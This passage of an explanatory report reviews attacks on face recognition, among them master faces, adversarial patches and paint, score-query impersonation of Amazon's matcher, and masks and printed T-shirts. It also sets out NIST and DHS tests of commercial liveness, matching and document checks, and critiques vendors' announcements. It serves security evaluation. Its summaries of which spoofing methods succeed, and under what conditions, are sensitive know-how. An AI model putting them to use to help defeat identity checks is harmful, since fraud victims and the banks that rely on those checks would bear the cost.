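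The master faces did no better on the collection that had supplied much of their development data. This suggests that a master face's success depends mainly on the model, not on the people it was developed to match. Frontex, the European border agency, recommends that automated gates use an FMR no higher than the same 1 in 1,000, so these master faces would work poorly against a gate with a newer model.

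Terhörst and colleagues also estimated how well a master face could do against an ideal model. In their account, each template is a point on a sphere in d dimensions, and two templates match if the distance between them is no more than r. The capacity N is the largest number of people the model can keep apart, with every pair more than r from each other. The coverage C is the largest number of those people who can all match one master face. The greatest possible share of people matched is then

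maximum share = C(r, d) / N(r, d)

As the number of dimensions rises, the capacity grows exponentially but the coverage grows only at about the cube of that number, so the share of people one master face covers shrinks towards zero. In the paper's illustration, the best master face covers 12.5% of people in two dimensions and 7.5% in three. Working models commonly use 128 or 512 dimensions. The researchers solved the problem only for three to ten dimensions and extrapolated the rest, so their estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

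The estimate also assumes that the model tells everyone apart perfectly, which no real model does. Master faces mostly look very young or very old, probably because the older models were bad at telling people in those groups apart. Better training on these groups would therefore improve both security and fairness.

The 2022 study tested existing master faces, so it does not rule out that new ones made for newer models could work. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), an extension of the original work, made master faces for more recent models and reported high impersonation rates against combined 2D and 3D recognition. These findings are compatible because a master face can work well on the model it was made for and fail on others. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) covers Amazon's matching service and FMRs as strict as 1 in 100,000,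 but it did not test the attack on any real deployment.

### Patches and paint on live faces

Some recent studies have again used live people, though mostly to test evasion. For *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues filmed ten people wearing a patterned patch. ArcFace, the open model they had used to develop the patch, misidentified the wearers in 63% to 72% of video frames. FaceNet, an older open model they had not used in development, misidentified them in 92% to 99%.

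FaceNet is easily disturbed, so this result is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. In digital tests, a control patch that the researchers had not optimised defeated FaceNet 68% of the time and ArcFace only 6%. The results on these two models are therefore weak evidence of how well the optimised patch would work against a stronger unknown model. The researchers list commercial systems as an open question.

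Simulations can also overstate how well a pattern works on a real face. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested painted patterns on ten open models. When they used an image generator to add their best pattern to photographs, the models' average accuracy fell to 26%. When they painted it on 20 volunteers, accuracy fell only to 80%, from 99.5% without paint. The simulation ranked the patterns and models in roughly the right order, so it is useful for comparing attacks but not for predicting how often they will succeed.

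Evasion might be easier in practice than it was in the experiment, because the researchers took all of each volunteer's pictures on the same day, in good and consistent light, which made them unusually easy to match. A reference photograph several years old would match less closely, so the paint might defeat the software more often. Several volunteers also said that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they were wearing a pattern. These were false rejections of the owners and do not suggest that paint could unlock somebody else's phone.

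*From Pixels to Reality* (2026) points out that researchers seldom test the closed commercial cameras that organisations buy. Its demonstration uses commercial services and a real camera, but again for evasion. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, describes an important exception, a three-dimensional adversarial attack that got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access control systems in physical tests. This result shows that a laboratory attack can work against finished products, but it counts products rather than attempts, so it does not show how reliably the attack worked on any of them.

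### Amazon's matcher at a strict threshold

Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, tested whether the threshold of 99 that Amazon recommends for police use of Rekognition also stops deliberate impersonation. They did not know the model, but they could see the similarity scores between each target's enrolled photograph and up to 100 pictures they chose. They then submitted a generated face and recorded whether it matched the target.

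| Attack, on one public collection | Success at 80 | Success at 90 | Success at 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, as the researchers reproduced it | 21% | 9% | 0.3% |
| New method, partial version | 99.7% | 98% | 56% |
| New method, full version | 99.9% | 99.8% | 93% |

Across three collections, the full version of the attack succeeded 92.80% to 96.87% of the time at the strict threshold, and the partial version up to 63.50%. The earlier method succeeded at most 0.60% of the time at that threshold according to the paper's text, or at most 0.33% according to its detailed results.

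Kim and colleagues submitted image files directly to the service, so the test involved neither a camera nor presentation attack detection (PAD). They acknowledge that physically presenting the generated faces could distort them and that PAD could block the attack. They also argue, correctly, that PAD would not remove the weakness because it is in feature extraction, but an attacker at a gate would still have to get past PAD.

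The attack also needs the similarity scores, but a gate or banking app normally tells the user only whether the check succeeded. Success at the strict threshold stayed low until about 50 queries, then rose sharply. Hiding the scores and limiting the number of comparisons are therefore sensible defences, although Kim and colleagues note that an insider might still see the scores.

On three open models, with the threshold set for a false match rate of about 1 in 1,000,000, the attack succeeded between 33% and 89% of the time. It succeeded only 0.13% of the time on another model, whose published design makes it behave less like the one the researchers used to develop the attack. That result is promising, but a determined attacker might adapt the attack to this design, which the researchers did not do.

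### Screen pictures in place of people

In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) describe an optical attack that superimposes the target's face on the attacker's before the light reaches the camera. They see it as a threat to biometric kiosks and commercial indoor security systems. Their experiment involved no live people and used pictures on a laptop screen in place of attackers, which made the test simpler and easier to repeat. They conclude that using human subjects would not change their main findings, but their own presentation attack detection (PAD) results give good reason to doubt this.

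With the attack at full strength, the three presentation attack detection (PAD) models passed about 80%, 89% and 95% of the frames as live. With no attack, they passed about 90%, 95% and 94% of the plain screen pictures. A face on a screen is itself a common presentation attack, so good PAD should have rejected most of those pictures. Two of the models passed slightly fewer frames after the researchers added the second face. Because the models were already failing without the attack, the experiment cannot show whether the attack would get a living person past PAD that works.

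The matching results come from five open models at FMRs of 5% and 1%. Even 1% is 10,000 times as lenient as an FMR of 1 in 1,000,000. The table gives the results at 1%.

| Matching model | Frames accepted as the chosen target | All frames accepted as an impostor | Videos with at least one accepted frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0% | 0.04% | 2% |
| VGG-Face | 2.8% | 2.8% | 19% |
| AdaFace | 5.5% | 5.5% | 22% |
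| buffalo_l | 7.3% | 7.3% | 27% |
| ArcFace | 0% | 13.7% | 81% |

ArcFace appears to be the most vulnerable, but it never accepted a frame as the chosen target. In nearly all its errors, it matched the blended picture to someone who was in neither original photograph. At a false match rate of 1%, a face compared with 98 uninvolved people would match at least one of them about 63% of the time, if the comparisons were independent. Those errors may come more from the lenient threshold than from the attack. They could let someone through a 1:N door that accepts any employee, but not into a particular customer's bank account. MagFace resisted the attack best, but it failed to recognise about 15% of the genuine pictures.

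### Photographs, masks and T-shirts

An ordinary photograph often works better than these elaborate attacks when the system doesn't check whether the face is live. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier tests of printed photographs and replayed videos. With few exceptions, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of attacks accepted as the person being impersonated, was above 90%.

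The algorithms that recognised genuine users best also tended to be more vulnerable. This makes sense, because software that works well in poor light and with cheap cameras will also match a printed photograph despite its flaws. An organisation that buys a better matcher without PAD may therefore gain no protection against photographs.

Masks have given more varied results. In the older tests that Ibsen and colleagues reviewed, most algorithms accepted more than 78% of three-dimensional masks. A later test used silicone masks of eight people on two commercial systems. When the systems were set to a false accept rate of 0.1%, up to 28.20% of the attacks succeeded, but at 0.01% the systems stopped them. A strict threshold probably helps more against masks than against photographs because a mask is a less exact copy of the face. But eight people are a small sample. If masks of 30% of people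 could pass, a test of eight randomly chosen people would still include none of those people about 6% of the time.

Border authorities have also identified T-shirts with a printed face as a possible attack. Ibsen and colleagues report that two face recognition systems accepted about 99% of such attacks in an earlier study. The best of five general presentation attack detection (PAD) methods had an equal error rate of about 12.5%. The researchers then designed a check for whether the detected face is where the person's head should be, which perfectly separated the attacks from genuine users on their test images. The check would not stop a mask worn over the face. More generally, PAD makes far more errors on kinds of attack that were missing from its training data.

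### Why results shrink in the field

The main experiments differ in almost every condition that affects whether an attack would work in practice.

| Study | Goal | Models | Threshold | In front of the camera | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues, eyeglasses | Both | Two fully known | Almost no ordinary false accepts | Three live people | None |
| Shmelkin and colleagues | Impersonation | Three fully known | About 1 in 1,000, or as recommended | No camera | None |
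| Terhörst and colleagues | Impersonation | Six not used to develop the attacks | 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 | No camera | None |
| Borsukiewicz and colleagues | Evasion | Ten open | Tuned to the volunteers' photographs | Twenty live people | None |
| Kim and colleagues | Impersonation | Amazon's and several open | 99 for Amazon, about 1 in 1,000,000 for the others | No camera | None |
| Fitzsimmons and Czajka | Impersonation | Five open | 1 in 20 and 1 in 100 | Pictures on a screen | Three models that passed most plain screen pictures |

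None of these six studies tested impersonation by live people against a commercial product with a strict threshold and effective PAD. To estimate how an attack would do against such a product, one would have to multiply several shares:

success in use = success in the original test × share that transfers × share that survives the camera × share that passes PAD

Each share applies only to the attacks that survived the previous step. If a hypothetical attack succeeded 90% of the time on a known model, and the other shares were 30%, 50% and 20%, it would succeed 2.7% of the time in use. No single study has measured all four shares for the same attack, so a reported success rate of 90% is compatible with almost any success rate in use.

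Face recognition can be much harder to attack when the attacker doesn't know the model, as the master faces showed. *FACESEC* (2021), an evaluation of five face recognition systems, found that knowing a model's architecture helps a black-box attacker much more than knowing its training data. A manufacturer therefore gains some protection by keeping its design secret, but loses much of that protection if its product contains a public model that attackers can study.

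The camera removes much of the detail that a digital attack relies on. In one digital experiment by Sharif and colleagues, altering the whole face worked every time, with an average change of 1.7 brightness levels per pixel. Printing and scanning alone introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, so a printed version of the attack would probably fail. Bolder patterns survive better, but changes in light, distance and expression still weaken them.

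Most of these tests left out presentation attack detection (PAD), which makes attacks harder. How much it helps depends on the product, which is why the United States government tests commercial products separately. In consumer tests, a flat photograph unlocked most phone models, which shows that the protection can be very weak.

Limits on attempts also matter, but they work differently on commercial services and on locks. Kaznacheev and colleagues cite a default limit of ten requests per second on one paid service, at which 10,000 queries would take about 17 minutes, so the limit would delay an attack but not prevent it. A phone that demands a passcode after five failures is a much greater obstacle. Sharif and colleagues report that their least successful pairings fooled a model without a threshold about one time in six, and note that this might be enough where attempts are unlimited but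 not where the system restricts them.

Staff can stop some attacks that software accepts, but not at an unattended door or in a banking app. The faces Kim and colleagues generated did not look like their targets to a person, so an officer who saw both pictures might well notice the difference. Sharif and colleagues designed their eyeglass frames to be inconspicuous but did not test whether observers would find them suspicious.

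### Why results may also understate the risk

Researchers usually report the success rate of one attempt or one video frame, but an attacker may get many, which raises the chance of a false accept. In the *Ghost Attack* experiment, buffalo_l accepted 7.3% of individual frames but at least one frame in 27% of the videos. If the frames had been independent, almost every video with about 85 sampled frames would have produced at least one false accept. The increase was much smaller because frames of the same two faces tend to succeed or fail together.

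Attackers can gain more by changing targets, because success rates can vary widely between people, as the eyeglass pairings showed. Researchers often choose targets at random, while a criminal can keep trying until an account opens. The man who opened 47 accounts at ABN AMRO needed a supply of identities, but no particular one. At the hypothetical 2.7% success rate, someone who tried 1,000 accounts would expect 27 successes and 973 failures, so a bank that looks for patterns in failed checks across accounts, and not only within each one, has a good chance of noticing.

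Attackers can choose which product to attack and which method to use. An impostor can look for the bank with the weakest check, and the cheapest door terminal may be weaker than any open model in a study. Criminals also have little reason to use adversarial patterns where a photograph, a blended picture or a forged document works. If one laboratory method rarely succeeds in the field, that is therefore weak evidence that the system is secure.

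Cameras and lighting also protect only against attacks that go through the camera. In the Vietnamese and Spanish cases, the suspects allegedly interfered with the picture itself, a risk that tests with printed glasses or masks do not measure.

Old equipment may be the most neglected reason that results differ outside the laboratory. The master faces failed on models from 2019 to 2021, but a door terminal bought before then may still run an older model, and there is no public count of how many do. Owners can be slow to update these devices even after a manufacturer publishes a fix. Attacks also improve during a device's life. The earlier method that Kim and colleagues reproduced, from about 2023, succeeded 0.3% of the time at Amazon's strict threshold, and within three years the success rate rose to 93%. A terminal used for ten years will face attacks that didn't exist when its manufacturer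 tested it, so its owner needs to have the installed version retested periodically.

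## United States government tests of commercial products

Academic researchers mostly attack face recognition models that anyone can download, so their results are a poor guide to the products that banks and government agencies buy. NIST and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) test those products. NIST runs developers' software on stored pictures, while DHS uses volunteers, phones and identity cards at the Maryland Test Facility, an independent biometrics laboratory.

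### NIST's 2023 baseline for liveness software

In early 2023, 45 developers sent NIST 82 algorithms for presentation attack detection (PAD). *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports how they performed on about 21,000 genuine presentations and 20,000 attacks of nine kinds. All the algorithms were passive, meaning they judged a finished picture and didn't require the person to do anything. NIST at first kept the kinds of attack secret to discourage developers from tuning their software to them, and later named only those that several developers' algorithms detected well.

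Five of the nine kinds of attack could be used to impersonate someone. The table shows the share of these attacks that the software missed when NIST set the threshold so that the software wrongly flagged 1% of genuine pictures.

| Kind of attack | Best algorithm | Tenth best | Four algorithms combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and screens | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| The same, in a closer view | 0.5% | 6% | 0% |
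| Flexible silicone masks | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 7% | 47% | 0.4% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 13% | 59% | 10% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 1.2% | 42% | 0.6% |

On type 1, the median algorithm missed about 90% of the attacks, far more than the tenth best, and 13 of the 82 missed every one. The algorithms did much better on photographs and screens, where four missed none of the 1,417 attacks. But every algorithm made more errors when NIST used a closer view of the same pictures, which suggests that the software had relied partly on the surroundings. The perfect score on silicone masks comes from only 207 pictures. An algorithm that missed 1.4% of such masks would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 207.

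The ranking also depends on which error the buyer cares about. Ngan and colleagues suggest limiting false alarms at automated gates, where nearly everyone is honest, and limiting missed attacks for access to bank accounts. One of iProov's algorithms tied for last on attack type 1 when false alarms were limited to 1%, but came first when missed attacks were limited to 1%. It had refused to process 1.6% of the genuine pictures, and NIST counts refusals as false alarms, so these alone put it over the first limit. To meet the second limit, it had to flag 6.9% of genuine pictures. For attack type 4, even the best algorithm had to flag 20%, which few banks would accept.

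Combining algorithms helped considerably. Ngan and colleagues added together the scores of four of the more accurate ones, and the total matched or beat the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation attack. Evidently, one algorithm often caught attacks that another missed. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because NIST chose algorithms that had already done well on the same pictures. Each of the four took between 2.0 and 3.7 seconds per picture on NIST's server, so running them one after another would take about 11 seconds. That would be too slow for a busy gate but acceptable for opening a bank account.

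These were prototypes from 2023, and NIST did not test products that use special sensors or ask the user to respond to a prompt. The results are therefore a baseline for software that relies only on an ordinary picture.

### The first Homeland Security demonstration

In DHS's Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD), the facility separately tested the three components of a remote identity check: deciding whether an identity document is genuine, matching a selfie to the photograph on the document, and PAD. It gave the vendors aliases in the results.

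Presentation attack detection (PAD) results varied widely among the 21 systems, which DHS had chosen as broadly representative of the state of the art. The median miss rate for attacks with printouts and screens, the cheapest kind, was 2%, but one system missed 88%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. A bank using that system would be poorly protected despite the low median.

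Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. An active system controls the capture and often asks the user to move or follow a prompt, while a passive one only analyses the result. The active systems accepted between 41% and 94% of genuine users, with a median of 85%. Their error rate was 20% for people aged 46 and over, compared with 9% for those aged 18 to 45. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that DHS had wanted systems to reject fewer than 3% of genuine users, and that no active system met this target.

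In the matching test, DHS asked for a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 and measured the rate each system delivered. Of 14 systems, four had at least three times the requested rate and five had no more than a third of it, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*. Customers may therefore get much less security than they requested, or reject more honest people than necessary. The remedy is to measure the rate on the customer's own kind of pictures, but this takes far more data than most customers have.

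DHS also tested 12 document validation systems on 1,000 genuine and 1,000 fake identity cards but did not release detailed results. In the next round of tests, some of these products performed badly.

### Matching selfies to identity cards

That round, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), ran from July 2025 to January 2026, according to *Separating Signal from Noise*, a page by Microblink, one of the vendors that took part. For each measure, DHS set a minimum standard, which it calls a threshold, and a stricter goal. The results appeared in early 2026, again under aliases.

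In the matching track, 16 systems compared selfies of 1,632 volunteers with photographs on state identity cards. According to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*, all the pictures came from ordinary phones, as they would when somebody opens an account at home. A system met the minimum if it falsely matched no more than 0.05% of impostors and wrongly rejected no more than 5% of genuine users. The goals were 0.01% and 1%. Both the minimum and the goals also limited how often a system could fail to extract a face from a picture.

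Ten systems met every minimum and five met every goal, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Three systems wrongly rejected more than half of the genuine users. Yevgeniy Sirotin, a scientist who presented the results, said these failures might come from how the systems were configured or from difficulty processing the images. Some products struggled to crop the face from the identity card, but the selfies caused little trouble.

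Because the usual false match rate comes from pairing people at random, DHS also calculated a rate for impostors who resembled the cardholder in age, sex and race. This rate was 11 times higher on the median system. Only seven of the 16 systems had an acceptable rate for similar impostors, and three met the 0.01% goal.

Shufti, one of the five vendors that met the ordinary goals, published detailed counts from its test in *Shufti Recognised As A Top Performer in DHS RIVR 2025* (Fayyaz, 2026).

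| Impostors | Comparisons | False matches | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairings | About 7.9 million | 146 | 0.0018%, or 1 in 54,000 |
| Similar age, sex and race | About 250,000 | 50 | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 |

The second rate is almost 11 times the first, a ratio similar to the median system's. Fayyaz writes that the 50 false matches are within the rally's "threshold and goal expectations". Their rate of 0.02% meets the minimum requirement of 0.05% but is twice the goal. A system that exactly met the goal would have produced about 25 false matches. Shufti can still say that it met every ordinary goal, because DHS counted the result for similar impostors separately.

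At a rate of 1 in 5,000, someone who borrows one card from a stranger of the same age, sex and race would almost certainly fail. The difference from the ordinary rate matters more to a bank facing a criminal with many stolen documents. If the comparisons were independent, a criminal with cards from 500 similar people would have about a 10% chance of matching at least one, compared with about 1% at the ordinary rate. Siblings and carefully chosen lookalikes would probably do better, because the test paired people by broad traits, not facial resemblance.

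Researchers already knew about this effect. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) has an annex on it, and *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) links it to facial features related to race and gender. DHS then measured it in commercial products under the conditions in which banks use them.

A buyer could respond by requiring an ordinary FMR ten times lower than it needs. Stricter settings reject more genuine users, but good products reject few enough to allow for this. Shufti's software wrongly rejected at most 0.67% of genuine users on any combination of phone and identity card, against a goal of 1%.

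### Telling real identity cards from fakes

Document validation produced the worst results of the three tracks. Seven systems examined pictures of genuine and fraudulent identity cards. Four missed the minimum standard for accepting genuine cards and five missed the minimum standard for rejecting fakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The table lists the four systems with the most informative published figures. The vendors' names come from Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

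| System | Genuine cards rejected | Fake cards accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (Microblink) | 3.15% | 0.88% |
| 5 (Incode) | 0.6% | 13.79% |
| 3 (vendor not named) | Figure not reported | Just under 5.7% |
| 4 (vendor not named) | Over 97% | Over 10% |

System 4 performed worse than chance. It accepted fewer than 3% of genuine cards but more than 10% of fakes, so a card it accepted was more likely to be fake than one it rejected.

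Biometric Update concluded that none of the seven systems was robust. That is a fair description of the other six but a little harsh on Microblink's, which met the minimum on every measure and the goal for rejecting fakes.

Accounts of the test material differ. Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* describes more than 2,000 genuine cards from 23 states and Washington, DC, while Biometric Update mentions only Maryland and California. The difference matters because performance in the earlier demonstration depended on which state had issued the card and which phone had photographed it. Results on one state's cards may not hold for another's, and none of these results can be extended to foreign passports.

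### Liveness checks

The PAD track covered 6 active and 12 passive systems. Paravision (2026) reports that the tests used 645 volunteers, three phone models and three classes of attack. Class A attacks are cheap, such as printouts and screens, class B attacks take moderate effort, and class C attacks require special equipment or more money.

Ten of the 18 systems met the minimum for accepting genuine users, but only four met the minimum for stopping attacks. Two systems, one active and one passive, met both. The gap was wider among the 12 passive systems, where eight accepted enough genuine users but only one stopped enough attacks. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports the best results.

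| System | Type | Attacks accepted (APCER) | Genuine users rejected (BPCER) | Met both minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | Yes |
| Idemia | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | Yes |
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 6% | No, the limit for genuine users was 5% |

Identy.io's system narrowly missed the standard, and only on iPhones. On Android, it rejected 3.4% of genuine users, according to *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). A bank worried about fraud might reasonably prefer it to both systems that passed.

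Incode, which entered both groups, says that DHS published the error rate for the worst single subtype of attack within the worst class, which is a stricter measure than an average.

Each published rate comes from only part of the test, and a small sample can produce a perfect score by luck, as with NIST's silicone masks. Identy.io's result is excellent, but its true rate is unlikely to be exactly zero.

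The active and passive figures are not directly comparable either, because DHS tested active systems with people using them live but ran passive systems on pictures it had already collected. A passive product could do better or worse in a real app, depending on the quality of the selfies the app captures.

The two rounds of DHS tests also do not show whether PAD is improving. Four of 21 systems stopped every attack in the demonstration, compared with one of 18 in the rally. The products may have become worse relative to the attacks, but the vendors, attacks and standards may all have changed between rounds. Measuring improvement would require testing old and new versions of the same products against the same attacks.

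### When only one check stands in the way

Many frauds have to get past only one of the three components, so a bank that uses all three does not always have three layers of protection.

| What an impostor presents | Check left to stop them | Errors in the rally |
|---|---|---|
| Their own face and the genuine card of a similar stranger | Matching | About 0.02% for Shufti |
| Their own face and a fake card with their own photograph | Document validation | 0.88% for Microblink, 13.79% for Incode |
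| An artefact that imitates the cardholder, with the genuine card | PAD, and matching if the likeness is poor | 0% for Identy.io, 1.7% for Paravision, and more than the minimum standard allows for 14 of 18 |

In the second row, both the matcher and PAD should accept the applicant, as in half of the successful Hong Kong applications in the April 2025 case. If a group made 44 such applications, about six would succeed against a document check with Incode's error rate, compared with an expected 0.4 at Microblink's rate. These figures are only illustrative, because the rally used American cards.

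A bank with a weak document check therefore gains little by buying a better matcher. Vendors advertise their matching results from the rally most confidently, but matching is the component that already works best. The money would be better spent on validating documents or, where a document has a signed chip, on reading the chip instead.

The first row also leaves out genuine documents with blended photographs, whose detection NIST tests separately.

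### What the tests do not cover

The most important omission from these tests is injection attacks, like those alleged in the Vietnamese and Spanish cases. Ngan and colleagues explicitly excluded them, and the rally's PAD track concerned artefacts in front of a camera. In its announcement, Identy.io calls injection the fast-growing threat and says its product prevents it, which may be true, but the zero result in the rally is not evidence for that claim.

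The tests also differed from attacks by a determined criminal, who can change the attack after each failure. NIST used publicly documented attacks and applied the same stored pictures to every algorithm, which made the comparison fair. DHS's staff had more freedom because they tested live systems, but they too needed a repeatable set of attacks to compare vendors.

Incode notes that DHS tested a fixed configuration, while customers' systems get continual tuning, and presents this as a reason to expect better results in use. Sometimes it will be, but customers can also change the settings, and a bank may loosen the liveness check to turn away fewer honest applicants. A useful contract would require the vendor to state the error rates at the customer's actual settings and to measure them again after an update.

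Lighting and camera quality vary more at home than in a laboratory, and *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026) points out that PAD has to work where nobody can control them. The rally used only recent phones and volunteers who came to a test facility. People with older phones or less confidence could have more trouble, and some would give up without being recorded as false rejections.

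The DHS tests also left out human review, so their error rates apply only up to the point where a person takes over. A bank that combined Microblink's document check with Paravision's matcher and PAD would see about 3.7% of honest applicants fail at least one component, at the rates in the rally and if the errors were independent. Those applicants would need another attempt or a member of staff, even though these products were among the best in the test. If the reviewers approve nearly everyone, as Clear's enrolment staff apparently did, they will also approve most of the impostors whom the software caught.

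### How vendors announce their results

DHS publishes results under aliases, and each vendor decides whether to reveal its alias. At least five companies in the PAD track have revealed theirs: Paravision, Idemia, Identy.io, Incode and Aware. Together they account for seven of the 18 systems.

Those seven include all four systems that met the minimum for stopping attacks. The other 11 all missed it, and none appears to have a publicly named vendor. Counting only the announced systems gives a pass rate of 57% (four of seven), but the rate for all 18 was 22%.

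Companies that come forward also choose which results to mention. Aware (2026) announced that its active system stopped every attack in classes A and B, and that its passive system stopped every attack in class C. Neither statement means that a product stopped all three classes. The passive system fell short of the minimum for stopping attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. Since it stopped every class C attack, its failures must have been in classes A and B, which matter more because they are cheaper and more criminals can afford them.

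Paravision said its passive system outperformed the best active one in both security and user experience. By "best" it meant Idemia's, the only active system to meet every minimum, so the comparison leaves out Identy.io's 0%. The user experience comparison is even weaker, because it sets the 2.3 seconds Paravision's software takes to process a picture against the 23 seconds a person takes to complete Idemia's whole procedure. DHS asked users how satisfied they were with the active systems but not with the passive ones.

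Two companies can claim to lead the same track. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says it ranked first in matching selfies to documents. Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* emphasises the company's low rate of false matches, 26 in nearly 8 million comparisons. Both claims can be true if IDEMIA ranked first on a different measure, such as how rarely its software rejected genuine users, so a buyer needs to know which error each company means.

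Incode's announcements are the most misleading. In its article on the PAD track, Incode says it had the "lowest document fraud rate (DFRR)" in the document track. DFRR stands for document false rejection rate, which measures the share of genuine cards that the software rejects, not fraud. Incode's software accepted 13.79% of fakes, too many to meet the minimum standard. In a separate article, Incode says its system identified fraudulent documents at the rates the programme's goals required, but the published figure contradicts this.

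According to the same article, the document track also tested liveness and resistance to injection. Other accounts describe a narrower test. Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase* describes the second phase as authenticating identity documents and the third as dealing with presentation attacks. Incode says its results show performance the government considers sufficient for high-stakes use. Identy.io, Paravision and Aware all state that the results are not a DHS endorsement.

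Anonymity is defensible because vendors take part voluntarily, and the weaker ones might stay away if DHS published their names. The public would then know less about the range of products on sale, and might never have learned of the 88% error rate in the earlier demonstration. But anonymity also means that the companies with the worst products can keep selling them to customers who don't know how they performed.

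Buyers can fix much of this themselves by asking every bidder whether it took part, under which alias, and with which software version. They can then look up the full results, including the measures missing from the announcement. A vendor that took part but will not give its alias probably did badly. Large buyers such as government agencies could require bidders to answer.

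## Standards, certificates and laws that set the acceptable risk

A vendor that avoided the Homeland Security tests, or did badly in them, can still show buyers a laboratory letter or a certificate. Each document is based on a fixed number of attacks and a limit on how many may succeed. The limit is often above zero, and a bank or agency that relies on the certificate accepts the remaining risk, partly on behalf of its customers.

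### A testing standard with no pass mark

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the main international standard for testing presentation attack detection (PAD), specifies how laboratories should run and report tests but sets no maximum error rate. It also does not cover assessing the security of the whole system, according to IEC (2023).

A product cannot be "ISO certified". iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022), a guide from an American laboratory, explains that NIST, which oversees the accreditation of such laboratories, forbids them and their clients to claim this. A laboratory can confirm only that it followed the standard when testing. It sets the number of attacks and the pass mark in its own test programme.

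In 2022 iBeta offered two levels of presentation attack detection testing, the first using cheap artefacts and the second using more expensive ones. iBeta, not its clients, chose the attacks. Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up* reports that iBeta has since added a third level for sophisticated, targeted attacks on face systems. The British company Yoti was the first to pass it, while several others were still trying, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness*.

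The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, runs a certification scheme with its own limits. The scheme has two programmes, one for face checks used to open accounts and one for biometric components such as fingerprint sensors. Under the Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), an accredited laboratory makes artefacts of 14 kinds for each of 15 people and tries each artefact ten times, for 150 attempts per kind and 2,100 in all.

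| Test | People | Kinds of artefact | Attacks | Most that may succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iBeta Level 1, liveness only | 10 | 6 | 900 | None |
| iBeta Level 1, full system | 6 | 6 | 360 | None |
| iBeta Level 2, liveness only | 10 | 5 | 750 | 1% |
| iBeta Level 2, full system | 6 | 5 | 300 | 1% |
| FIDO, face checks | 15 | 14 | 2,100 | 10 of 150 for any kind, and 84 overall |
| FIDO, components, stricter levels | 15 | 14 | 2,100 | 10 of 150 for any kind |
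| FIDO, components, looser levels | 15 | 14 | 2,100 | 22 of 150 for any kind |

iBeta's first level looks strictest because it allows no successes, but its artefacts are the easiest to detect. Eight of FIDO's 14 kinds are more demanding, and the laboratory tailors four of those to the product. A product could pass iBeta's first level perfectly and still fail FIDO's test.

A pass mark for attacks also doesn't measure how often a product rejects genuine users, so a product that rejected everyone would pass. The 2023 edition of the ISO/IEC standard introduced a measure that combines accepted attacks with rejected genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR*. Buyers should ask for both error rates at the same setting.

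### Zero successes in 150 attempts

A perfect score does not prove a perfect product. If a product accepts a share p of attacks and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in 150 attempts is (1 − p)^150. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 2%

If no attack succeeds in a test, the highest plausible success rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. Showing that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds would therefore take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

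The attempts in these tests are not independent, because the laboratory uses each artefact repeatedly. FIDO's 150 attempts per kind of artefact involve only 15 artefacts, one for each person. If each artefact either always worked or never did, the test would amount to 15 independent trials, and even if no attack succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as 18%. The actual upper limit lies between 2% and 18%.

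Repeated testing also raises the chance that a flawed product passes. Suppose a product accepts 1% of attacks with one kind of artefact and none with the others. It would have about a 22% chance of rejecting all of 150 independent attempts with that artefact. If its maker took the test five times without improving it, the chance of at least one pass would be about 71%. Vendors usually have good reason to fix a fault before retesting, but a buyer who sees only the final letter cannot tell whether they did.

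### What a FIDO certificate leaves out

FIDO also tests whether strangers match by chance, but its most common level for face checks requires only 25 people. They form 300 pairs, enough to show a false accept rate below 1 in 100. The stricter level uses 100 people, who form 4,950 pairs, and requires a rate below 1 in 3,000. FIDO requires 80% confidence for both limits, lower than the 95% above.

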